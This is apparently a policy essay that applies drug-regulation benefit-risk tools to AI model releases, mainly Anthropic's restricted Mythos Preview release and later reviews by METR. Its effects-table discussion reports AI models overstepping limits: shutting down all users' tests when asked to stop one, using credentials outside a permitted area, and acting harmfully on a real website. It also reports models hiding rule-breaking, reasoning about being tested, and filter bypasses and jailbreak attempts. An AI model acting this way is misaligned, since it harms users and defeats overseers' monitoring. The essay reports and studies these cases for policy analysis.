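Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues surveyed 933 Australians and found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). This gives little guidance on how much risk is acceptable, because respondents didn't have to give anything up for that level of safety.

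Other questions included a trade-off. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Bostrom's simple formula gives 33% as the acceptable risk for the same 20 extra years of life.

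The answers on delay also conflict with Bostrom's way of counting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in 10 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save about 370 million lives on average. So if AI could prevent most deaths, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Respondents may not have believed that AI could do this, or they may have cared about their descendants and about humanity surviving at all, which Bostrom leaves out. A single yes-or-no question can't separate these explanations, but a choice experiment that varied the risk, the benefit and the delay could. It could also show whether old or ill people accept more risk, as Bostrom would expect.

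American opinion looks similar, though the question was less precise. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. "Proven safe" doesn't specify how much risk a regulator should allow. Tolerance may also be falling. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, 64% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, up 12 points from 2024.

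Only 23% of the Australians in Noetel's survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, which is a reason to let a government set the acceptable level of risk. But most of the leading developers are American, and Australians don't elect the American government. The vaccine RotaShield shows how a decision based on one country's risk tolerance can affect others. Stopping its use was reasonable for American infants, but rotavirus was killing more than 400,000 children a year worldwide, nearly all of them in poorer countries, where the vaccine's 1 in 10,000 risk would have been well worth taking. Replacement vaccines did not arrive until the mid-2000s.

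## What does a filled-in assessment of a real AI model look like?

American health officials could recommend RotaShield for all infants or for none, but AI companies have options in between. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than earlier ones at finding security flaws in software and working out how an attacker could exploit them. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, on condition that they used it for cybersecurity.

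The case suits the drug regulators' tools better than most AI releases would. The condition gave a general-purpose model a stated use and a known group of users. Claude Opus 4.6, already available to the public, was an obvious comparator.

### The decision and its alternatives

The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to publish its findings within 90 days.

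Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the company's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The policy requires stronger safeguards for four abilities, which include help with chemical and biological weapons but not help with cyberattacks. A company that looked only at those thresholds could have put the model on general sale with filters against weapons requests.

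The system card also contains a one-sentence benefit-risk judgment. Anthropic believed that the model's potential, especially for defending software, was "sufficient to justify the seemingly-manageable risks that its behavior can pose". This covers the risk that the model misbehaves. The main reason for the restriction was misuse, and there Anthropic wrote that wide access could speed up attacks as well as defence, but did not compare the two.

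Anthropic had four main options:

- Withhold the model. Staff had used it since 24 February and would presumably have carried on. Anthropic could still have searched other people's software and reported the flaws, as it did for more than 1,000 open-source projects.
- Choose restricted release, as it did.
- Release it generally, with safeguards. Filters can block dangerous requests, but Anthropic did not think its own were strong enough yet, and planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Opus model.
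- Publish the weights.

### A value tree

Many people who would never use the model depend on software that it could help someone repair or attack, so a value tree for this decision has to include them:

- Benefits
  - Software flaws fixed before attackers use them
  - Faster research, programming and other work
- Harms
  - Attacks that people carry out with the model's help
  - Damage the model does by breaking rules while it works
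  - Catastrophes, through weapons or through sabotage by the model

Finding a flaw doesn't count as a benefit on this tree, because users are no safer until somebody fixes it. The finding should still have a row in the effects table, marked as an early sign.

The tree also leaves out the value of keeping Anthropic at the frontier, which would be much the same for any strong model. Sabotage by the model could fit under either of the last two harms, so an assessor has to separate those harms by size to avoid counting sabotage twice.

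### The effects table

Anthropic has not published an effects table for Mythos Preview. The table below is an illustration in roughly the European format. It uses only figures Anthropic had released by 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the decision. They come from the system card, the separate *Alignment Risk Update* published the same day, and a May progress report titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). "Serious" flaws are those rated high or critical in severity.

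| Effect | Measure | Comparator | Result | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found (early sign only) | Number in the first month or so | Partners' earlier rate of finding flaws | More than 10,000 by about 50 partners; several report a more than tenfold rise in their rate | Partners' own counts | Anthropic, May |
| Flaws fixed in Firefox | Number found and fixed in one version | Opus 4.6, on an earlier version | 271, over ten times as many | Different versions; effort not reported | Anthropic, May |
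| Serious flaws fixed in open-source projects | Share of those reported to maintainers | Not reported | 75 of 530 | Early days; some fixes go uncounted | Anthropic, May |
| Faster work of other kinds | Staff's estimate of their productivity | No AI at all | About 4 times as high | Opinion; wrong comparator for the public | Anthropic, system card |
| Attacks prevented | Number or cost | Not reported | Not reported, apart from one $1.5 million bank fraud | One example chosen by the company | Anthropic, May |
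| Attacks enabled | Number or cost | Not reported | Not reported | Only tests of ability exist | Anthropic, system card |
| Rule-breaking by the model | Attempts to get round restrictions, as a share of responses | Opus 4.6 showed deceptive behaviour more than twice as often in tests | Less than 0.01% | Mostly earlier versions; monitoring may miss cases | Anthropic, system card |
| Catastrophe | Probability | Earlier models | From the model's own actions, "very low, but higher than for previous models"; from known chemical or biological weapons, "very low but not negligible" | Words only | Anthropic, risk update; Anthropic, system card |

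### Which cells are solid

The best-supported claim is that most of the flaws are real. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model had rated serious. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but found that only 1,094 were serious.

Only the Firefox row has both a completed benefit and a named comparator. Mozilla searched a different version of the browser each time and may have searched harder with the new model, but these differences probably don't explain all of the more than tenfold improvement.

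Most of the open-source flaws had been found but not fixed. The model had rated 6,202 findings serious, and Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the same day's count for flaws of every severity, with 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported to 281 projects. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw from the model, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. An assessor could fairly add this burden to the list of harms.

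The two rows that matter most to the decision are empty because nobody reported how many attacks the model had prevented or could have enabled. The nearest figure is the score on CyberGym, a test in which AI models try to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws from a description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. But the same ability helps both defenders and attackers, so the score could go in either row and doesn't measure which side would gain more.

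The fourfold rise in productivity has a different weakness, because staff were comparing the model with having no AI, whereas a member of the public would otherwise have used Opus 4.6 or a competitor's model. Anthropic also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that each contribution was smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind.

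### A rarer but worse kind of mistake

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Similarly, if a new model broke rules half as often but did three times the damage each time, the expected harm would rise by half. The effects table gives a rate but no measure of damage.

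The damage so far has been modest but worrying. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test on a server, it shut down every user's similar tests, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions.

In February, Anthropic held the model back from its staff's automated tools for 24 hours while a team looked for dangerous behaviour, the first time it had done so. This testing missed the most concerning incidents, which appeared only later, in ordinary internal work. The team concluded that it hadn't tested enough of the long tasks in which such behaviour occurs. In about 29% of transcripts from another set of tests, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

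The published rates also depend on what is counted. Anthropic reported that earlier versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. It found no clear case in the final version. To turn that into an upper limit on the rate with the rule of three, an assessor would need to know how many transcripts of the final version Anthropic searched.

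### What the table can decide

The table supports restricted release over withholding the model. Anthropic could have searched open-source code on its own, but it needed access from companies such as Cisco or Microsoft to search their private code. The partners could also fix their own software, which is faster than waiting for volunteers. The known harms came mostly from Anthropic's internal use, which withholding the model would not have stopped.

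Choosing between restricted and general release is harder. The best evidence for restriction is the row on open-source fixes. If finding flaws is fast and fixing them is slow, attackers with the same model could exploit many flaws before anyone repairs them. But the table has no figures for how much more crime general release would have caused, or for what ordinary users lost under restriction.

A break-even calculation can still show what the choice depends on. Anthropic suggested that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, while calling the figure hard to estimate. The public got a filtered version of a similar model on 9 June, so the restriction cost other users nine weeks of access. Cybercrime over nine weeks would cost about $87 billion. Suppose that 100 million people would have used Mythos Preview if Anthropic had released it in April with weak filters:

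| Rise in cybercrime | Extra cost over nine weeks | Gain each user would need, compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $87 million | Under $1 |
| 1% | $870 million | About $9 |
| 10% | $8.7 billion | About $87 |

Both the number of users and the rises in crime are invented. Immediate release looks easy to justify at the low end and very hard to justify at the high end. The calculation also counts a dollar stolen from a non-user as equal to a dollar gained by a user, and it leaves out rare attacks that could shut down hospitals or a power grid. Both points are reasons to favour restriction, and they rest on judgments that the figures in the effects table can't settle.

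Releasing the weights openly would carry a higher misuse risk than general release, because attackers could remove the filters, but it would let researchers study and adapt the model freely.

### Drugs that only some people may handle

The FDA has its own form of restricted release. Since 2007 it has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when it judges that a drug's benefits would otherwise not outweigh its risks. Most REMS programmes that restrict distribution limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Examples include the natalizumab register and the pregnancy tests required for the acne medicine isotretinoin.

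Sodium oxybate, a treatment for narcolepsy, is probably the closest match to Mythos Preview. It is a form of GHB, which people have used to sedate and assault others, so its restrictions protect both patients and other people. A certified pharmacy checks each prescription and sends the medicine directly to the patient.

Anthropic likewise vets organisations, limits what they may do and monitors how they use the model. But it lets partners go ahead even when its monitoring flags a request, because defending software often involves the same steps as attacking it. This may be the right choice for trusted partners, but it makes vetting them more important.

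The vetting failed early. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and that it still had access two weeks later. Drug programmes also fail, and in most years of the 2010s the FDA received more than 200 reports of pregnancies among women taking isotretinoin. Each of those failures harmed one family, whereas one intruder with a powerful hacking tool could harm thousands of people.

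The FDA also enforces a REMS. It can penalise a company that ignores the programme, and it usually requires the company to report after 18 months, three years and seven years on whether the programme works. Anthropic wrote its own conditions and can change them. It reported sooner, after 45 days, but had not said in advance what result would make it widen or end its programme.

Restricting access to a product can give some companies an advantage over their competitors. The maker of sodium oxybate patented its distribution system, and some drug companies used restricted distribution as a reason not to sell samples to makers of cheaper copies, until Congress gave those makers a right to sue in 2019. In Glasswing, some of the world's largest technology companies got the model before smaller rivals and most hospitals and water companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced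 on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, and acknowledged that power, water and health care had not been well represented. Under the law on REMS, the FDA must not unduly burden patients' access, and an assessment of a restricted AI release could include a similar check on who is left out.

### One model, two configurations

In the expansion announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other company had either. One week later it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity filters lifted.

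An assessor would want to know what had changed in a week. Anthropic's evidence at the launch included more than 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the filters across a wide range of requests. They found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. This is much better evidence than Anthropic had in April.

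The filters pass any request they flag on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but a biologist would run into the filters in most of their work, while someone planning a holiday might never notice them. Anthropic planned to give a few biologists a version without the biology filters.

The four options in April were not strictly alternatives, because a company can release one configuration to everyone and another to a few, much as regulators can approve the same drug for different groups under different conditions. The assessor then needs a separate effects table for each configuration. The row on rule-breaking could start from the same tests in both tables, since the underlying model is the same, but the rows on attacks and ordinary benefits would differ a great deal.

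The arrangement has lasted. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that the public could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In October Anthropic moved its security customers to three levels of access. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If so, users regained some of the benefit that the filters had taken away, at no extra risk.

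### Undoing a release

An effects table describes a drug as if the decision were final, but how much uncertainty a company accepts before releasing a model should depend on how easily it can undo the release.

| Option | How the company can undo it | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Release the model later | Damage from internal use, or theft of the weights |
| Restricted release | Close the partners' accounts | What partners or intruders have already learned or built |
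| General release with safeguards | Switch the model off for everyone | What users have already done with it |
| Open weights | No reliable way | All the copies, and whatever people build from them |

Anthropic had to use the switch three days after releasing Fable 5. On 12 June the US government ordered it to keep both new models from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

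The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of the filters and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. By that comparison, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests.

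An AI model can be withdrawn from all its users in an afternoon, which no drug regulator could do with a medicine. That speed also made it possible for the government to act without much explanation. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. By contrast, the FDA held a public hearing on the evidence before it withdrew Makena. A written assessment would have given the government and Anthropic a comparator to argue about.

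If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have protected anyone from copies already downloaded. This is a strong reason to demand far better evidence before an open release than before a hosted one, even when their benefit-risk tables contain the same figures.

### Seven months of results

By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Fixes to open-source software accumulated far more slowly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public list of open-source findings. On 2 November the list contained 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected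 19 of 34 published reports.

The figures don't quite support VulnCheck's description of this as a staggering failure. Most of the findings on the list were not yet public, so 217 out of 37,966 is not a success rate for repairs. VulnCheck also found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, which suggests the list is missing some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the list covers only open-source software, so it leaves out fixes that partners make to their own products. Even so, Anthropic had expected many more patches within about 90 days of its reports, and five months after the May update the list shows few of them.

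VulnCheck also reports that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many attackers would have found the same flaws without Anthropic, so the row on attacks prevented is still empty.

The row on rule-breaking has changed most. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted harmfully and dishonestly on a real public website during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Pogorelec reports a later test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers around its models. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The April figure of less than 0.01%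 came from an earlier model doing ordinary work for Anthropic's staff, so it measures something different. But many Glasswing partners use these models to probe computer systems' defences, and for them the test with weakened barriers may be the better guide.

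## Does a written assessment improve the decision?

Anthropic might well have made the same choice if it had drawn up a table like the one for Mythos Preview before it announced Project Glasswing. Drug regulators have used these formats for about ten years, but they don't really know whether writing an assessment this way leads to better decisions. No agency seems to have given the format to only half its reviewers and compared the results. Most of the evidence is the opinion of people who filled in the forms, along with a few accounts of cases in which doing so changed somebody's mind.

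### What assessors reported

Between January and May 2013, the EMA tested the effects table on nine drugs already under review. The rapporteur for each drug filled in the table, on time and with little help, and circulated it to the committee alongside the assessment report. In a short questionnaire afterward, the rapporteurs on average said they liked the table. They thought it displayed the key issues well and could make the agency's reasoning easier to follow for the committee and the public. They also wanted to write it earlier in the procedure, make it part of the benefit-risk section, and find a better way to show results from several trials.

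This is weak evidence because the questionnaire went to the people who had written the tables, not to the committee members who had to use them. All nine drugs were also at least 120 days into a 210-day procedure, so the tables probably summarised opinions the assessors had already largely formed. The EMA followed the advice in a second pilot later that year, with at least ten drugs planned and tables due by day 80.

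The EMA's benefit-risk project aimed at transparency, consistency and communication, and did not set out to show that decisions would improve. Richnow (2017), in *Benefit-Risk Assessment of Human Medicines within the Drug Approval Process*, traces the project to a working group that the agency's medicines committee set up in 2006. The group concluded that expert judgment would remain the basis of the assessment, and that numerical methods might help by giving reviewers a structured discussion. Later researchers have also mostly studied communication. *A practical approach to communicating benefit-risk decisions of medicines to stakeholders*, for example, examines whether a summary template helped regulators in emerging markets to document and explain their decisions.

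The European reports do not fully explain the assessors' reasoning. *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* examined one report that had an effects table and discussed how important the effects were. But the assessors had not recorded how much weight they gave each effect, or which other benefits and risks they had considered and left out. The lecanemab reports omit the same information.

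The FDA has better evidence that the exercise can change reviewers' thinking. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*, describe a 2019 application to sell ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, to people who had not yet had a heart attack or stroke. In the main trial, 7.7% of patients on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, against 8.5% on placebo, while 2.2% had major bleeding, against 1.0%. So among 1,000 patients, the drug prevented about 8 heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease and caused about 12 cases of major bleeding.

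Ticagrelor's benefits outweigh its harms if a heart attack, stroke or death is on average more than one and a half times as bad as a major bleed, although someone who only counted events would reject the drug. FDA decision analysts asked the reviewers to weight the outcomes. Working through the weights led the team to re-examine some key uncertainties, and it approved the new use with more confidence.

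In another case, in 2023, the agency had to decide whether to approve the first contraceptive pill that American women could buy without a prescription. The company's study had flaws, so nobody could tell how reliably women would take the pill. The analysts used the participants' previous contraception, if any, to estimate how often such women would become pregnant without the pill. This gave the official who had to sign the approval a baseline for comparison. An AI developer could do much the same by asking a sample of users what they would have done without the model.

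These accounts come from people close to the work, since Eggers used to direct the staff who did it. Reviewers also had to ask for the help, so they were probably already stuck in these cases. And a team can become more confident without being right. Still, assigning weights could plausibly help, because people then find out which uncertainty their answer depends on.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's framework did not settle the dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that, like lecanemab, clears amyloid from the brain. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two almost identical trials with about 1,640 patients each, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After adding later data, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the CDR-SB scale. In the other trial, the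 high dose did no better than placebo. About 35% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, compared with 3% on placebo.

The FDA's clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no and one was uncertain. At the same meeting, an FDA official said the agency was not using the fall in amyloid as a stand-in for benefit to patients.

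Seven months later the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid. Accelerated approval requires only an effect on a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the FDA told Biogen to run another trial to confirm that the drug helped patients. Three members of the advisory committee resigned. A congressional investigation later found that the agency had spent nine months considering ordinary approval and about three weeks considering accelerated approval. In December 2021 the EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug, because the two trials had conflicting results and nobody had established that removing amyloid helped patients.

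Both agencies had a structured format and the same two trials, and they broadly agreed about the results. They disagreed about how much the failed trial should count against the successful one, and about whether a fall in amyloid was good enough evidence of a benefit to memory. Amyloid had fallen in both trials, including the one in which patients did no better, but the drug's supporters replied that too few patients in that trial had received the full dose for long enough. A reviewer could write either view in the benefit row of the FDA's format without breaking its rules.

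The written record did let anyone see what the FDA had overruled and why, because the agency published the statistical reviewer's objections with the other reviews.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, kept aducanumab from wide use after the FDA had not. In April 2022 it said it would pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Very few people took it, and in January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, so the question the FDA had put off was never answered. The company said it wanted to spend the money elsewhere and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

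### What an approval system depends on

Medicare's decision is a good example of the surroundings that the FDA relies on. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because several conditions hold, partly thanks to the law and partly thanks to how the industry is organised. They then ask which of them hold for frontier AI. In simplified form, their answer in 2024 was roughly this:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
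|---|---|---|
| Regulators can define the product | A specific molecule, which the law defines | Developers and customers keep modifying models, and there is no clear measure of which versions are risky |
| They know who makes it | Companies need patents and register their drugs | A few well-known developers, though cheaper methods could add many more |
| Tests can measure the risk | Known side effects, and enough patients to estimate rates | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
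| Outsiders can see the tests | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Companies hesitate to share information, and document their tests unevenly |
| Outsiders can see the development | It is hard to sell a drug that insurers and doctors don't recognise | Large training runs need data centres that others can notice, but smaller changes could go unseen |
| Other institutions help | Doctors, pharmacists, insurers and courts | Early versions at most |

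Regulators of frontier AI are closest to being able to identify developers and notice large training runs. They are furthest from being able to measure risk, which Carpenter and Ezell consider perhaps the most important obstacle. The other main obstacle is enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development. Enforcement is harder when developers are foreign, because a model's harm can cross borders and a country with lax rules may attract the laboratories that a stricter country wants to control.

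Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval of AI models. Drug regulation also began without the conditions that AI regulation now lacks. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale, but not block them beforehand. Pharmacology and the statistics of clinical trials developed alongside the law. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, could teach regulators in a similar way.

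They also acknowledge that their suggestion has a weakness, because the worst AI risks could do lasting damage before anyone learns from experience. The drug regulation system took most of a century to develop, while companies now replace their AI models every few months.

Their comparison with banking gives less reason to rely on written assessments alone. Stress tests, which estimate how a financial institution would cope with a bad scenario, existed before the 2008 financial crisis, but none of the scenarios included a severe enough fall in house prices. A structured assessment can similarly examine every danger on its list thoroughly and still omit the most important one. American government agencies also employed more than 60,000 bank examiners as of 2022, and far fewer people check AI developers.

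### Reviewing without the power to refuse

An FDA reviewer has the raw data behind a company's figures and can recommend refusal. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful, because the company has to make the case for approval. Much of the value of a drug's effects table probably comes from these conditions, since companies know in advance who will read their evidence and what standard it must meet. The aducanumab case suggests that the regulator also has to stay independent of the company. The FDA worked unusually closely with Biogen and even wrote a joint briefing document with it for the advisory committee.

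METR is the closest AI equivalent of such a reviewer. On 20 October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues published its assessment of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

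Agreeing that a model is safe because it can't do much is a bit like agreeing that a drug is safe because the dose is too small to have any effect. The agreement no longer holds as the dose goes up, and developers intend to keep making their models more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

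The terms of the review were much weaker than an FDA reviewer's. METR described it as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its methodology but kept all its conclusions. The review came out three months after the date it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released newer models.

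Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that it had given them company hardware and a place to work. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact non-public information.

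Anthropic redacted heavily in the first large assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. It allowed METR to say that the redactions mattered and to describe in general terms what was missing. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, which is the kind of evidence other experts would want to see.

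Drug regulators also withhold information from the public. *Strategy for communicating benefit-risk decisions* explains that the EMA's public report is an extract from a complete one, which would also have included the company's answers to the agency's questions. But *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment* points out that the EMA publishes a report on every application it approves or refuses. Outsiders can therefore compare its judgments across many drugs. The agency has also seen all the evidence when it decides, even if the public sees only part of it.

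METR's reviews seem to have had some effect on what Anthropic writes. After finding the February report's case on automated research inadequate, METR (2026) published an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed. The August version led to a new disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

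Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July. Outsiders can't tell how much the review contributed. METR's finding did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, whereas a company whose drug application fails has to produce more evidence.

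Cotra has a more basic worry about reviews of this kind. She thinks it is too early for outsiders to audit AI companies, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Aducanumab's reviewers could argue about 0.39 points on a scale that everyone understood, whereas METR had to argue about whether words like "low" fitted a large amount of mixed evidence. A fixed format would at least help with this problem by making companies state claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

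### Who would have to prove what

Several proposals would give a government the power that METR lacks. They differ mostly in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and METR's October review is a useful test case. Suppose an official has read it and believes that the risk is probably low but that the company's evidence is far from adequate to rule out something worse. Under drug law, the official would have to refuse approval because the company's case is inadequate.

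Members of Congress had proposed three main AI bills by early December 2026, none of which is law. The news outlet Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's approach, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The official in the example could withhold approval, depending on how the regulator defined the standard. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the developer act first and has no binding federal safety standards, so the official would have to make the case that the model was dangerous.

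The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, also seems to put that task on the government, but would make it easier by placing government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which gives them a reason to be careful even where the regulator can't prove anything. Liability works less well for the largest harms, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

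Anthropic's own proposals have changed over time. In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which developers would issue risk reports every six months and pay an independent evaluator with access to the full reports to review them. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. The framework offers several options for how the agency would block a model, without settling on one. Under one option, the agency could act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, but not on its own judgment of the risk. With only METR's review, the official in the example could not act under this option, because METR's best guess was that the risk was low.

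The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would have put an even heavier burden on the regulator. According to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, so the official with METR's review would have had no case. Drug law is nearly the reverse. The FDA kept natalizumab off the market for more than a year without having to show a court that the drug would cause an epidemic of brain infections.

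The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although in June Anthropic had opposed doing so unless the federal law was at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in its framework. Anthropic later said that the wording on state law was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that wording. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. He reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

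The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between these. Companies that sign it (Meta declined) have to send the AI Office a report on a new model, normally before its release, explaining why it meets their own criteria for acceptable risk. They also have to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is much like one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Nobody has to accept the company's explanation before the release, but under the AI Act the European Commission can ask questions afterwards, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn.

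| System | Needed before release | If the evidence is inconclusive | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | The agency's approval | The drug stays off the market | Required |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator's approval | The regulator can withhold approval | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | No approval | The release goes ahead unless the government can show danger | None reported |
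| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No approval, but evaluators work inside the company | The same, and the company is liable for some harms | None reported |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | No approval | The release goes ahead unless a court accepts that catastrophe is imminent | None reported |
| EU code of practice | A report to the AI Office | The company decides, and the Commission can step in later | Not required |

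The last column shows the biggest difference from drug regulation. The obligations for developers in Anthropic's June framework contain no test of benefits either, although one of their stated aims is to preserve room for innovation. There are decent reasons to leave benefits out of a law. Customers can judge whether a chatbot is worth paying for, and an agency that had to rate its value to society would be slow and open to political pressure. An agency that only applies a limit on risk can also tell companies more clearly what it expects.

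The decision becomes difficult when a model is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, as in METR's review. An official who can withhold approval then has to decide how much doubt to accept, which is hard to do without considering what people would lose without the model. The FDA faced the same problem under a law that didn't define "safe", and it ended up weighing benefits in every case.
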